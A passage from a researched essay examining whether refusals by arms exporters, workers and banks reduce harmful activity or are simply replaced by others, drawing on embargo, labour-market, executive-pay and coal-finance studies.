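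*Irrelevant Or Malevolent?* (2005), an article on UN arms embargoes in civil wars, argues that governments rarely enforce these embargoes and that the embargoes benefit suppliers willing to break the rules. Even if such suppliers replace the full quantity, the terms of sale have changed, and they may ask the buyer fewer questions than the original exporter did.

### What happens to arms companies and civilians

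Klomp (2024), in *Targeting profits*, found that the revenues of major defence companies dropped significantly after an arms embargo began. This suggests that they could not fully make up the lost sales by selling the same goods elsewhere or delivering them by another route. The loss appeared mainly in countries with a strong rule of law or effective control of corruption, which fits the evidence from share prices. How well a company coped also depended on how diversified it was.

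So embargoes cost the companies that obey them money. We can't tell from this whether the buyers went without, because a competitor in another country may have taken the order. An exporter can use the same result to argue that refusing to sell costs domestic firms money, while the effect on the war depends on who replaces them.

An embargo can also have the opposite of its intended effect. Jadoon and Early (2024), in *Embargoes, weapons, and violence*, studied governments under embargo between 1989 and 2004. They argued that a government whose army is short of weapons may rely more on violence against civilians to deal with threats at home, and that weapons from sellers outside the embargo, or in breach of it, should reduce this tendency. Their data supported both claims, and both the amount of weapons and who supplied them mattered.

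When replacement is low, a government's refusal to sell has a larger effect, but some of that effect may fall on civilians. The wider evidence does not settle how often this happens. *Arms embargoes*, a review by the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, covered 16 reports and found mixed results on whether embargoes help prevent mass atrocities or closely related harms. Only one of the 16 dealt with mass atrocities themselves.

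### What ties a buyer to one exporter

People who say "if we don't sell it, someone else will" are usually defending sales by one country. The evidence on such sales is largely case histories. In a 2023 analysis, the Stimson Center called for large quantitative studies of what buyers do when American supplies decline. The analysis itself offered reasons why buyers might stay, along with two cases.

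Switching costs are the main source of this lock-in. Besides paying for new parts, maintenance and training, the buyer has to make the new equipment work with what it already has, which may be impossible. The old fleet also still depends on the old supplier. If buying from a rival breaks that relationship, the buyer can lose parts and maintenance long before its new aircraft are ready, which is most dangerous for a country that expects an attack soon.

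Financial ties can also make it hard for a buyer to switch suppliers. Some countries can afford advanced weapons only because the exporter pays for part of them through military aid, and another seller may not offer the same help. Others have invested in factories that make parts for the exporter's aircraft under joint production agreements, and would lose much of the benefit if they switched.

These ties are strongest when the exporter withholds only some goods or services. If it refuses to supply new bombs but continues to service the aircraft, the buyer has a good reason to maintain relations. A complete cut-off removes that reason, and the Stimson Center acknowledges that it can force the buyer to look for another supplier. A narrow refusal may therefore lead to much less replacement than a total one.

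American officials often defend arms sales by arguing that they give the United States influence over the buyer. They also argue that the buyer would easily find another seller. These arguments are in tension, because the influence depends on the buyer needing the seller. If Saudi Arabia could easily switch to Russian weapons, threatening to withhold American ones would have little effect.

### Pakistan turns to China

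The United States has repeatedly cut military supplies to Pakistan, most notably after revelations about Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme and after military coups. Each cut gave Pakistan a reason to look for other sellers, and it feared India too much to go without weapons.

Pakistan turned to China, whose deliveries rose noticeably during American suspensions, according to the Stimson Center. China has been Pakistan's largest supplier since the 1960s, with more than 40% of its arms imports. The United States stopped supplies more than once, which makes this case better evidence than a single suspension, where the timing could easily be a coincidence. But because China also sold Pakistan many arms between suspensions, only the increases during them count as possible replacement.

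The replacement weapons also differed from the American ones. During the Cold War, China mostly sent Pakistan small arms, light weapons and other less advanced equipment. The Soviet Union could have supplied weapons as sophisticated as the American ones, but Pakistan bought almost nothing from it, even when American supplies were short. Buying from the Soviets would have meant changing sides in the Cold War, a much larger step than changing supplier. A country could thus have several possible sellers but be politically able to buy from only one, whose weapons were less advanced.

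Pakistan's F-16 fighters show how long the difference in quality between American and Chinese aircraft lasted. The United States first made them available under President Reagan, and Pakistan has continued to value them for their performance and as a symbol of its standing. Pakistan even made limited concessions to Washington to keep them supplied and maintained, which it would have had little reason to do if Chinese aircraft had been equivalent.

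The gap narrowed over the decades as China's exports became more modern. China and Pakistan now jointly produce a fighter, the JF-17, and have secretly worked together to copy American equipment. In the 1970s, the claim that China would replace whatever the United States withheld would have been largely wrong about advanced weapons. It is much closer to the truth today, partly because the United States has been an unreliable supplier.

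### Turkey looks to its allies, then to itself

In 1975 the US Congress imposed an arms embargo on Turkey, a NATO ally, after Turkish forces occupied part of Cyprus. The embargo lasted until 1978. Later disputes, including several over Turkey's treatment of the Kurds, led to further restrictions.

The Stimson Center found that these restrictions did not dramatically increase purchases from America's rivals. When Turkey could not buy from the United States, it bought overwhelmingly from other NATO countries, whose equipment fitted the systems it already had. The United States remained its largest supplier. People who argue that someone else will make the sale usually warn about Russia or China, and that warning was mostly wrong here.

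Allies may also decline to replace a supplier that withdraws. In 2019, several EU countries that might have replaced American weapons suspended some arms sales to Turkey after its operations against Kurdish groups in northern Syria. EU foreign ministers also agreed to take strong national positions on exports to Turkey.

The main counterexample is Turkey's purchase of the S-400, a Russian air defence system, despite American objections. The United States responded by removing Turkey from the international programme that builds the F-35 fighter. As of early 2023, however, Turkey was pressing Washington for more F-16s rather than turning to Russian fighters, which suggests that buyers do not switch easily. It had threatened to buy the Russian Su-35, but many observers regarded this as a bargaining tactic. It had also refrained from activating the S-400 for fear of further sanctions and of losing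 Western aircraft.

Turkey's behaviour makes sense given what it already owned. It was the largest foreign operator of the F-16 and had built its maintenance system around the aircraft, so even switching to a European fighter would have required costly changes. A government can add one air defence system from a rival supplier without changing most of its forces, but replacing the core of an air force requires much wider changes.

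The most complete replacement came from inside Turkey. The shortages of 1975–78 led it to invest in its own arms industry, and the investment continued after the embargo ended. The share of its defence equipment that it bought abroad has since fallen from 70% to 30%, and Turkey has become a significant exporter. The embargo doesn't explain all of this, since a growing country with a large army might have built an arms industry anyway. Still, Turkey's case supports the exporters' best long-run argument, which is that a refusal that works for three years can help create a producer that no longer needs to buy from them.

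### Armed drones

The market for armed drones supports the excuse more strongly than either of these cases. The United States was an early leader, but it restricted exports of large armed drones such as the Reaper under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among exporting countries to limit the spread of missiles and similar systems. For years the United States supplied armed drones to only a few close allies and turned away several governments in the Middle East. China, which is not a member of the regime, sold armed drones to Iraq, Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Turkey, which had tried without success to buy armed drones from the United States, developed its own, the Bayraktar TB2, and sold it to many countries, including Ukraine, Azerbaijan and Ethiopia.

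Lock-in gave the United States little protection here because most of these customers had no American armed drones, and so had no fleet to maintain or crews to retrain. A small armed drone is also much easier to build than a fighter aircraft, and countries that could never afford an air force like Turkey's can buy one. New producers could therefore enter the market within years.

The replacements were not identical. Jordan put its Chinese drones up for sale within a few years of buying them, which suggests it was dissatisfied with them. The new sellers also did not attach the same conditions to how buyers could use the drones. But the alternatives were good enough for a government that mainly wanted to be able to strike targets from the air.

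It is harder to say how much of this trade was a response to American restraint. China and Turkey had their own military reasons to develop drones, and would probably then have looked for customers whatever the United States decided. Some buyers could not have afforded a Reaper, so counting every Chinese or Turkish sale as replacement would exaggerate the rate. A more cautious conclusion is that American restrictions did not keep armed drones from most governments determined to have them, and may have given competitors their first customers. The United States loosened its interpretation of the regime in 2020, partly in response to this competition.

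### Russia's lost exports

Russia's arms exports fell because it needed weapons for its own war in Ukraine and faced sanctions and American pressure on its buyers. The case is useful for studying what happens when supply shrinks, but Russia wanted to keep its customers, so it is a poor guide to how buyers respond to a moral refusal.

Before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russia was the world's second-largest arms exporter, though its share was less than half the American share of nearly 40%, according to the Stimson Center. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which tracks deliveries of major weapons, later estimated that Russian exports fell 64% between 2015–19 and 2020–24. The decline began before the invasion, so the war explains only part of it. Over the same period, the American share rose to 43%, and total deliveries worldwide hardly changed.

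A large part of the American increase went to Ukraine and other European countries, which were arming against Russia, rather than to the customers Russia had abandoned. The increase therefore doesn't by itself show that the United States replaced Russia, because world totals can stay level when some buyers go short if others buy more.

India is a better case to examine because it was Russia's largest customer. Russia's share of Indian arms imports fell from 55% in 2015–19 to 36% in 2020–24, while France and Israel supplied much of the rest. India had wanted to buy from more countries and produce more at home well before 2022, so some of this change would have happened anyway. Russia was still India's largest supplier because India had spent decades building its forces around Soviet and Russian equipment and could not quickly do without the manufacturers of its parts.

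### Rifles and fighter jets

Simple weapons should be much easier to replace than advanced ones. The Stimson Center points out that factories all over the world make small arms in large quantities and to similar standards, whereas few countries can build an advanced fighter. A buyer that loses its rifle supplier can switch to another country's rifles almost at once, and retraining takes little time.

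The embargo studies do not show this difference clearly. Recorded sales of small arms fell by about a third under embargo, and the strictest embargoes also cut deliveries of major weapons substantially. This is probably because rifles are easier to hide as well as easier to make. Smuggled rifles do not appear in customs records, while fighter jets are hard to deliver unnoticed. The true replacement rate for small arms is therefore probably higher than recorded sales suggest, and a single exporter of ordinary rifles has little reason to think its refusal will leave a determined buyer unarmed.

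Refusing to sell advanced weapons can have a large effect for several years. The effect lasts longest when the buyer depends on the exporter's existing equipment and the exporter's allies refuse too. Over decades, the buyer can finance a factory, a friendly power can improve its products, and old fleets wear out. Much of this happened quickly in the drone market because the technology was simpler and buyers had less equipment to replace.

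In the long run, replacement can also come from the embargoed country's own industry. If Turkey now makes weapons that it once imported, it has partly replaced those the United States refused to sell it in 1975. If Turkish companies also sell to countries that the United States would have turned down, total supply may end up higher than it would have been without the embargo, and the replacement rate for the original refusal could exceed 100%. An exporter trying to affect a war already under way can reasonably give this possibility less weight than the delay, because the war may have been over for decades by the time a new industry exists.

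## What happens when workers refuse or leave a contested industry?

When a worker leaves an arms factory, tobacco company or casino, someone else may replace them. Economists' guesses about the replacement rate range from near zero to near 100%, depending on the job. Resignations are a poor test of these guesses, because whatever made the worker quit may also affect what the firm does next.

Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, avoided this problem by studying workers who died unexpectedly. They used German social security records to identify about 34,000 deaths between 1980 and 2008 at firms with 3 to 30 full-time employees. They excluded anyone aged 65 or over, and anyone who had been in hospital or on long sick leave in the previous five years, because the employer might have expected those deaths. They matched each worker who died with a surviving worker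 of the same age, sex and education, and with similar pay, at a firm of the same size that had no death that year. The two groups of firms followed parallel trends before the deaths, so later differences between them are probably due to the loss of the worker.

The typical worker who died was a man in his forties who had been with the firm for about nine years. The average firm had 14 employees, so his absence was hard to overlook.

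### How quickly the vacancy fills

Some of these workers would have left anyway. By the first count after the death, about six months later on average, 13% of the matched workers had also left, so each death had removed an average of 0.87 of a worker from the firm. Total employment was down by only 0.34 of a worker because new hires and lower turnover had made up the other 0.53, a replacement rate of 61%. A year later the shortfall was 0.12 of a worker, and the rate had reached roughly 80% or more. After that, Jäger and colleagues could no longer distinguish the shortfall from zero.

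Even when a firm fills a vacancy, the new worker may be less good at the job than the one who left. To test for this, Jäger and colleagues looked at the pay of the coworkers who remained. If outsiders were perfect substitutes, a firm could hire one at the going wage and would have no reason to change its existing staff's pay. If outsiders are worse, or finding and training them is expensive, the people who already know the job become more valuable and the firm will pay more to keep them.

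In the first year after a worker died, full-time colleagues earned about €187 (0.7%) more than they otherwise would have, and the effect lasted about three years. Over five years, all the colleagues' extra pay totaled €4,241 per firm, or 13% of what the dead worker had earned in a year. The colleagues also became slightly more likely to stay with the firm.

The rise could have other causes. People may have wanted more money to stay because the workplace had become sadder or seemed more dangerous, but then more of them should have left, and fewer did. They may also have worked longer hours to cover for the missing colleague. Jäger and colleagues found no significant change in hours, though their data on hours covered only a few years and may have missed some overtime.

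After a death, the firms also hired people who were older and more experienced than their usual recruits, and who earned about €427 more in the first year. Employers seem to have looked for someone similar to the worker they had lost, and to have paid extra for that similarity.

Employers usually tell researchers that hiring and training a replacement costs about a month's pay. Jäger and colleagues estimated the cost from what the firms did, using a model of how employers set wages, and put it between 65% and 278% of a year's salary. The range is wide because the estimate depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The lowest figure allows for colleagues working longer hours. Assuming a different level of competition between firms, one that would fit other estimates for Germany, would have raised the cost to 440%, but Jäger and colleagues rejected that assumption because it implied a negative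 wage for new recruits. A simpler calculation doesn't need the model. Firms spent an average of €534 in extra pay on each colleague and gained 0.022 years of additional work, so they were paying about €24,300 for each extra year, close to a full salary.

For an ordinary worker at a small firm, "someone else will do it" is mostly wrong for the first few months and mostly right after two years, in terms of headcount. The German records contain no figures on output, so output could have recovered faster or more slowly than employment. The employer also loses money. Jäger and colleagues cite a 2013 American study of worker deaths by Isen, which found that revenue fell by more than the firm saved in wages.

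### Managers and specialists

The German evidence is less precise about the loss of specialists, which should hurt more. Colleagues' pay rose mainly when the worker who died had ordinary skills. When a manager died, the remaining workers' pay fell, especially in other occupations. One of the main results in Jäger and Heining's earlier version of *How Substitutable Are Workers?* was that pay in other occupations fell after a high-skilled or specialised worker died. The 2024 version finds the same pattern, but with wide margins of error because the sample includes few managers.

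If the remaining workers' pay falls after a manager leaves, it is more likely that they depended on him than that nobody missed him. Suppose a small engineering company loses its only designer. The machine operators can't do the design work, and without new designs they have less to make, so the company has less reason to pay them well. Unlike ordinary colleagues, who compete with each other for the same tasks, a specialist makes other people's work more productive.

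The number of similar workers nearby should also matter. In regions where the dead worker's occupation was rare, colleagues in that occupation gained about €187, compared with €122 where it was common. The gap was wider between sparsely populated regions (€250) and dense ones (€105). Neither difference is statistically reliable. When Jäger and colleagues put the regional results into their model, replacing a worker cost about twice as much where the occupation was rare.

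High unemployment did not make workers easier to replace. If anything, colleagues' pay rose more in areas where many people were looking for work, perhaps because employers had to sort through more unsuitable applicants. A long queue of applicants is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a worker can be replaced, unless those applicants can do the work.

The evidence suggests that scarce specialists take longer and cost more to replace, and that other people's work may suffer in the meantime. It does not establish a replacement rate. A specialist who wants to know how replaceable she is would learn more by counting the people who could do her job and asking how many would take it.

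### Why a death is not a resignation

Replacement should be quicker after a planned resignation than after a sudden death, because a person who resigns usually gives notice. She can finish her projects, explain her files and perhaps train her successor, and the employer can advertise the post before she leaves. The German firms were also small, and the effects were strongest at the smallest ones. In a company with 5,000 employees, a colleague can often take over.

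A worker who resigns also stays in the labour market, unlike one who dies. If she moves to a rival in the same industry, the industry loses nothing. If she moves to a different industry, she takes a job that someone else wanted, and that person may apply for the one she left. For these reasons too, the evidence from deaths probably overstates how much a contested industry loses when one person quits.

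Other differences run in the opposite direction. Someone who resigns on principle can explain why, and her colleagues may follow her or demand changes. The German firms were also ordinary businesses, such as manufacturers and service companies, that few applicants would have objected to working for, whereas an employer that many people refuse to work for has fewer people to recruit from.

Even a perfect measurement of replacement at one firm would not settle what happens to the industry. If a weapons company fills a vacancy by hiring from another weapons company, the second company now has a vacancy. The industry replaces the lost worker only when someone joins who would otherwise have worked elsewhere. Wages reflect whether people are willing to join and what it takes to persuade them.

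### What it costs to overcome reluctance

Adam Smith observed in 1776 that opera singers and dancers earned exorbitant sums, partly because performing for money was considered disgraceful. If public opinion changed, he thought, more people would apply and the pay would drop. Frank's *What price the moral high ground?* (1996) applies the same reasoning to modern jobs, using the example of two jobs writing advertisements, one for a charity and the other for a product known to cause serious health problems. At equal pay, the charity would have too many applicants and the other employer too few, so the other employer has to offer more, and the difference measures how much people mind promoting the harmful product.

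Frank asked students to choose between pairs of employers, and most wanted more money to work for the less responsible one. He also argued that, among college graduates, even crude measures of how morally satisfying a job is explained more of the differences in pay than the usual measures of education and experience. Women chose morally satisfying jobs more often than men, but men who chose them gave up just as much pay as women did.

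Employers have noticed the reluctance too. Frank quotes an older survey in which a railway executive complained that the robber barons of a previous era were still hurting recruitment. *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2024) reports that British American Tobacco and Philip Morris both told shareholders in 2015 that their image made hiring harder.

To measure the premium in Switzerland, Schneider and colleagues asked 177 students to rate how moral or immoral it was to work in each of 20 industries, then compared the ratings with the wages of about 32,600 employees between 2010 and 2016. After adjusting for workers' age, experience, duties and location, and for the industry's size and sales, they found that wages were 14.8% higher for each standard deviation increase in perceived immorality (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average).

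The researchers had chosen the first list of industries themselves, which could have biased the result, so they asked research assistants who did not know the hypothesis to draw up a second list of 50. With this list, the premium fell to 7.4% using students' ratings and 9.1% using ratings from a broader sample of the Swiss public.

Schneider and colleagues accept that unobserved differences between industries may explain some of the premium. Their first list of suspect industries included banking and lending, which pay well in many countries for reasons unrelated to moral objections to the work. The premium was smaller with the second list, which shows how much the choice of industries matters.

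Even if the whole premium comes from moral reluctance, it shows only that employers can find substitutes at higher pay. How much the industry shrinks depends on how many posts employers cut when pay rises. Take the 9% estimate, and suppose that employers cut posts by 0.5% for every 1% rise in pay. The industry would then be about 4.5% smaller than if nobody minded working there. If the people who refuse would otherwise have filled 20 of every 100 posts, others would fill 15.5 of those 20, a replacement rate of about 78%. If employers cut hardly any posts, replacement would be almost complete at the same premium.

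### Two markets in a laboratory

Schneider and colleagues set up labour markets in a laboratory to hold everything about a job constant except its morality. In the first experiment, 240 people competed in groups of six for work from computerised employers over 15 rounds. The work was to advise a client choosing one of ten options. Nine options earned the client a franc and paid for a child's malaria treatment through UNICEF. The tenth earned the client nothing and took a treatment away.

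Workers recommended one of the good options in the neutral markets, but in the immoral markets they had to recommend the harmful one and state in writing that it would save the most children. Both tasks took the same effort.

Workers' reluctance to do immoral work raised wages and reduced how much of it was done. Pay in the neutral markets settled close to the 2.90 francs that theory predicted. In the immoral markets it averaged 2.58 francs more, and the gap widened over the rounds, even though everyone could see how much the willing workers were earning. The neutral markets reached six jobs per round, while the immoral ones averaged fewer than four, so once the markets had settled, more than a third of the immoral work did not get done.

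This result depends on the employers' refusal to pay above a certain amount. In a second experiment with 354 people, Schneider and colleagues removed that limit and fixed the number of jobs at four per round. Computerised workers would take any job the humans left, for 15 francs each. The participants were told this, so they knew that refusing could not prevent the work.

The immoral job this time was to send a false statement about gun deaths to Americans and to move money from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association, which most participants regarded as unethical. Pay was again higher than in the neutral markets. In the last five rounds it averaged 0.95 francs, when it should have been 0.50 if nobody had minded. One participant asked to leave rather than take part at all, despite knowing that this would not change the donations and would mean giving up substantial earnings.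 (The researchers filled the seat with an assistant who had instructions to refuse every job.)

A wage premium can persist even when every worker who refuses or leaves is replaced, because many people do not want to do such work themselves, whether or not it happens without them. High pay in the tobacco industry therefore does not prove that refusals reduce smoking.

The laboratory experiments show that moral reluctance alone can create a premium, which the Swiss wage data could not show. They are less useful for predicting the size of that premium outside the laboratory, because the sums were small, the participants were mainly students, and nobody's livelihood was at stake.

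Evidence about good employers does not fill that gap, although people often use it that way. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *MBA Graduates Want to Work for Caring and Ethical Employers* describes a survey in which business graduates said they would give up 14% of their expected income, on average, to work for an employer with a better reputation for ethics. That choice was hypothetical, but Columbia Business School reports on field experiments in which Vanessa Burbano observed real job decisions on online labour marketplaces. In one of them, workers who received information about an employer's social responsibility asked for 44% less pay. But attraction to good work and aversion to bad work may differ in strength. Schneider and colleagues included a third kind of market, in which the job was to tell the truth about gun deaths and move money to the gun-safety charity. People were no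 keener to do this work than neutral work, and it paid no less.

### Who takes the job instead

Refusals affect who does the work as well as the price of labour. If the people who care most about harm refuse a job, the people who accept it will on average care less. George's older colleague relied on this when he warned that a more zealous chemist would take the post.

Schneider and colleagues could test for this selection because they had measured each participant's scruples beforehand. In a separate game, participants reported the roll of a die that only they could see, and they could earn more by lying, at the expense of another person and a charity. In the first experiment, 27.5% lied for gain. These people applied for the immoral work in 91% of the rounds, compared with 62% for everyone else. More than a fifth of the others never applied for it. The two groups behaved alike when the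 work was neutral.

The second experiment also showed how people behaved once they had the job. A worker moving money to the National Rifle Association could move 0.6 francs, or pay 0.2 francs of her own to move only 0.4. Workers moving money the other way could pay the same amount to do more good. Across both kinds of work, those who had lied in the game paid for the better outcome in 16% of cases, compared with 40% for the others.

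On these figures, a scrupulous person who takes the harmful job moves an average of 0.52 francs. If she refuses and a less scrupulous person takes it, the average rises to about 0.57 francs. Her refusal therefore increases the harm by about 9%, so the replacement rate, measured by harm, is about 109%. This rough estimate assumes that both groups limit harm in the harmful job as often as they did across the two kinds of work.

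Schneider and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that workers in the immoral job chose the better outcome more often than workers in the moral job, by 17 percentage points, even though the immoral job had attracted the less scrupulous people. The difference fell to 10 points and was no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for wages, so higher pay may have made these workers more generous. They may also have wanted to make amends. Attracting less scrupulous people therefore doesn't guarantee bad conduct, because the job itself can change how people behave.

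Outside the laboratory, this matters more in jobs that give workers more freedom. A chemist who designs a weapon, or a manager who decides how to market cigarettes to young adults, can make many choices that affect how much harm is done. A cleaner at the same company can make very few, so the next cleaner's scruples make little difference to customers.

### Executives in tobacco, alcohol and gambling

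Executives are freer than anyone else in a company to refuse or leave a contested industry, and American listed companies have to publish executives' pay. *Social stigma and executive compensation* (Novak and Bilinski, 2018) compares executives in tobacco, alcohol and gambling with those in other industries between 1992 and 2012. It uses about 82,600 yearly observations, of which 1,086 come from the three industries. It adjusts for the company's size, growth, profits, risk, lobbying and board quality, and for the executive's position and experience.

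Executives in tobacco, gambling and alcohol earned about $279,000 a year more than similar executives elsewhere (in early-1980s dollars), a premium of 24% of average pay. The premium was $643,000 in tobacco, $196,000 in gambling and $186,000 in alcohol. Chief executives received a larger premium than other senior managers, but finance directors still received $247,000. Since finance directors do similar work in most industries, a rare talent for running a tobacco company is unlikely to explain the premium.

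Novak and Bilinski tried several more ways to separate the effect of stigma from that of other traits of these jobs. The premium at tobacco companies was larger in states that spent more per person on preventing smoking. Executives' pay rose when they moved into one of the three industries and fell when they moved out, which suggests that the premium comes from the job rather than the executive. Companies that improved their image through charity and community work paid a smaller premium. In the arms industry, pay rose after a gunman killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in 2007. This last result is the least convincing, because American gun sales also surged in late 2008, and higher sales may explain some of the extra pay.

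Part of the premium compensates executives for damage to their careers. Chief executives in the three industries sat on 14% fewer outside boards than other chief executives, and those in tobacco sat on 35% fewer. Executives who left such a company had 68% lower odds of finding a new job within five years. An executive with no moral objection to cigarettes could still demand a high salary because of those prospects.

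Later research is divided. *The price of reputation* (Chen, Shen and Wang, 2023) also found higher pay in the same three industries, and pay there rose faster with company performance than it did elsewhere. But *Are There Any Negative Career Consequences for Executives* found no significant difference in pay between such companies and others, and no lasting effect of stigma on directors' careers. Its results contrast sharply with the American ones, so the premium may depend on national attitudes or on how a country's companies set pay.

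Workers' reluctance can hardly reduce the number of these jobs. A tobacco company needs one chief executive whether the salary is $1 million or $2 million, and it can afford either. If a candidate turns the post down, the company offers more or approaches someone else. The replacement rate for the post is close to 100%, and a refusal affects only the salary and the character of the person who accepts.

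If the wage premium partly reflects the industry's low standing, each public refusal to work there may still lower that standing a little and raise the pay the industry must offer everyone else. This is a version of Glover's spiral, and Smith's example of opera singers shows that it can also work in reverse, with pay falling as an occupation's standing rises. None of these studies measured how much effect one refusal has.

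### When most of a profession refuses

Most contested industries can find enough willing workers because only some of the population objects. The situation is different when most of the people able to do a job refuse to do it, as with abortion in Italy. The country's 1978 abortion law allows health workers to refuse to take part on grounds of conscience, except when the woman's life is in immediate danger. A large majority of Italian gynaecologists have used this right.

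*The Impact of Gynecologists' Conscientious Objection on Abortion Access* (Autorino, Mattioli and Mencarini, 2020) compares Italian regions. Where more gynaecologists objected, women waited longer for an abortion and were more likely to travel to another region for one.

Both effects mean that replacement happened but was incomplete in ways that a national total would not show. Suppose doctors in one region decline to perform 100 abortions, colleagues in the same region perform 70 of them, and 20 of the women go to another region. The replacement rate is 70% for the region and 90% for the country. Neither figure includes the cost of the journey or the extra weeks of waiting. The delay matters more here than it would for most services, because Italian law allows abortion on broad grounds only in the first 90 days of pregnancy, and a woman who finds another doctor too late may be unable to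 have one.

Figures on waiting and travel also leave out women who did not obtain an abortion in Italy, so they may understate the effect of the refusals. They could instead overstate it if regions with many objectors also have weaker health services, since women there would wait longer and travel more even without the refusals.

Doctors in Italy who refuse to perform abortions are harder to replace than workers in a normal labour market, for two reasons. Only trained doctors may do the work, and training them takes years, so a hospital cannot attract outsiders by raising pay, as a tobacco company can. Objecting gynaecologists also keep their posts while declining part of the work, so the hospital has to find a willing doctor in addition to the objector. A weapons engineer who resigns, by contrast, leaves a vacancy that a willing engineer can fill.

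Refusing while staying in a job may therefore be more effective than resigning, provided the employer can't dismiss the person who refuses. The Italian doctors have that protection by law, but employees of private companies usually don't. Those who refuse together, as some Google staff did over a military contract in 2018, depend on being too numerous or too valuable to dismiss.

Workers are also harder to replace when many refuse at once. The model that Jäger and colleagues fitted to the German firms implies that each additional hire in a year costs somewhat more than the one before, so replacing 50 people at once should cost more than replacing them one at a time. All the vacancies must also be filled from the same pool of candidates. If the skill is common and the employer is rich, higher pay will eventually attract enough people who mind the work less, and a mass refusal will only delay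 it. If the skill takes years to learn and most of those who have it refuse, there may be nobody to hire at any salary until new people have trained.

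## What happens when a company or bank leaves a contested business?

A company that objects to part of its business can close it, sell it, or stop supplying certain customers, and a bank can stop lending to an industry. Outcomes range from full replacement to almost none. Two careful studies of banks reached nearly opposite conclusions, and comparing them helps explain the range.

### Banks that stopped financing coal

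Coal mines and power stations are expensive to build and take decades to pay for themselves, so their owners usually borrow, through either bank loans or bonds that banks help sell. Between 2014 and 2021, 82 banks announced limits on financing coal. Green and Vallee (2024), in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, studied whether coal companies could raise the money elsewhere by tracking the borrowing of 486 parent companies from 2005 to 2021. These companies mined about 75% of the world's coal.

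The banks' policies varied widely. MUFG, a Japanese bank, ruled out financing new coal power stations and mountaintop-removal mines. Barclays also ruled out most new mines and expansions, and set a timetable for dropping companies that earned much of their revenue from coal. Green and Vallee scored each policy by the share of 14 kinds of financing that it would eventually prohibit, which gave MUFG 0.14 and Barclays 0.93.

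A declining coal company might borrow less regardless of its banks' policies. To separate the two causes, Green and Vallee measured each company's exposure to those policies by the banks it had used between 2009 and 2013, before the policies existed. They then compared companies of similar size in the same country, some of which happened to have used banks that later adopted strict policies.

Companies with one standard deviation more exposure borrowed about 20% less each year. Their long-term debt was about 28% lower and their total assets about 7% lower. After 2015, their coal-fired power units were 41% more likely to close in a given year, and the effect was much larger for small companies.

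The more exposed companies do not appear to have replaced the lost loans by borrowing more from banks without a coal policy. The estimate is a slight decrease in such borrowing, though the margin of error includes an increase of up to about 8%. The companies did not issue more shares either. Some might have turned to private lenders that do not appear in the main databases, so Green and Vallee read the filings of 38 listed American coal companies. The deals missing from their data amounted to only 1.4% of the debt they had recorded.

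The finance director of Whitehaven Coal, an Australian mining company, described a similar change. In 2020 he said the company's banking relationships were strong, but by 2023 he said coal producers were finding it increasingly difficult to attract outside funding.

These results imply a replacement rate near zero for the loans, but the rate for coal could be much higher. When one power station closes, others generate more electricity, and some of them burn coal. If the less exposed companies expanded to fill the gap, comparing them with the exposed companies would also exaggerate the effect of the banks' policies. Worldwide coal production was still growing when Green and Vallee wrote.

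The estimated effect on emissions depends heavily on this question. The working paper version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* put the reduction at about one gigaton of carbon dioxide equivalent, but this left out emissions from the electricity that replaced the lost coal power. Including them would cut the figure by about half, according to the paper. The abstract of the published version gives 0.62 gigatons, and refers to emissions from energy production instead of emissions from coal. The working paper's projections to 2050 also assumed that nobody would build coal plants beyond those already announced, which rules out one of the main ways replacement could happen.

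### Operation Choke Point

In 2013 the US Department of Justice began Operation Choke Point, a programme that pressed banks to stop serving businesses the department considered high-risk. Payday lenders, which make small, expensive loans due on the borrower's next payday, were among the main targets. The list of high-risk businesses also included legal sellers of guns, ammunition, tobacco and pornography. The department sent 60 subpoenas to banks and payment processors between February and August 2013. After years of criticism in Congress, the department declared the programme over in an August 2017 letter, The Intercept (2017) reported.

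*Defunding Controversial Industries* (Sachdeva, Silva and colleagues, 2024) uses the programme as a natural experiment, because the department pressured some banks and not others. The two groups of banks had been similar in size, profitability and lending to the listed industries. The study covers 5,670 firms between 2012 and 2016, using confidential Federal Reserve records of large banks' loans over $1 million. It excludes financial firms, including payday lenders, few of which borrowed from banks of this size anyway. It therefore doesn't show whether payday lenders, the programme's best-known targets, found other banks.

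The pressure led the targeted banks to cut the credit they offered to firms in the listed industries by about 4.6%, and by about 9.5% for firms with assets below $250 million. They also ended more lending relationships. In an ordinary quarter, 4.8% of firms lost a lender, and the pressure raised the chance of losing a targeted bank by 4.5 percentage points.

Other banks took over the business. Affected firms started new relationships 74% more often than usual with banks that were not under pressure, and kept more of their existing relationships with such banks. Their total credit, profits, investment and overall debt did not change significantly. For the average firm, the evidence is consistent with full replacement.

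Loan terms got slightly worse for smaller firms, which had to repay sooner and pledge collateral more often but did not pay higher interest. Small firms that already had a lot of debt also ended up with modestly less credit. Large profitable firms, however, increased their credit, perhaps to protect themselves in case more banks dropped them.

Sachdeva and colleagues may have put some banks in the wrong group, because the official list of targeted banks is redacted and they had to reconstruct it, mainly from expert testimony in a lawsuit by payday lenders. If so, the true effects would probably be larger than their estimates, but such errors could hardly explain why the firms found so many new lenders.

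### Why coal companies could not do the same

The most important difference between the two cases is how many lenders withdrew. The banks that adopted coal policies had provided about 60% of the industry's debt financing. Operation Choke Point affected only some banks, and the others still found it profitable to lend to the same firms. According to the University of Rochester's account of the research, such restrictions won't work unless they are broad and coordinated.

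The size and type of the loans also mattered. A gun shop or tobacco wholesaler that loses part of a credit line needs a few million dollars from another bank, which can easily check the borrower's accounts. A new power station may need hundreds of millions from a group of banks that understand such projects and are willing to wait decades to be repaid. Green and Vallee explain that changing banks is costly when the existing lender knows much more about the borrower than other lenders do.

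The two studies are therefore consistent. A bank that stops lending to an ordinary business has little reason to expect an effect beyond some inconvenience. A bank that stops financing coal could have a larger effect, though much of that depends on what other banks do. Neither study measures the effect of a single bank leaving coal while the others stay.

A bank may also announce a withdrawal without carrying it out. Earlier research on mountaintop coal mining, by Haushalter, Henry and Iliev, found no evidence that banks with policies against it had reduced their lending to the mining companies. Someone who looked only at the announcements might have concluded that other banks had replaced the lost loans, when the banks with these policies may not have cut their lending at all.

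### Selling the plant instead of closing it

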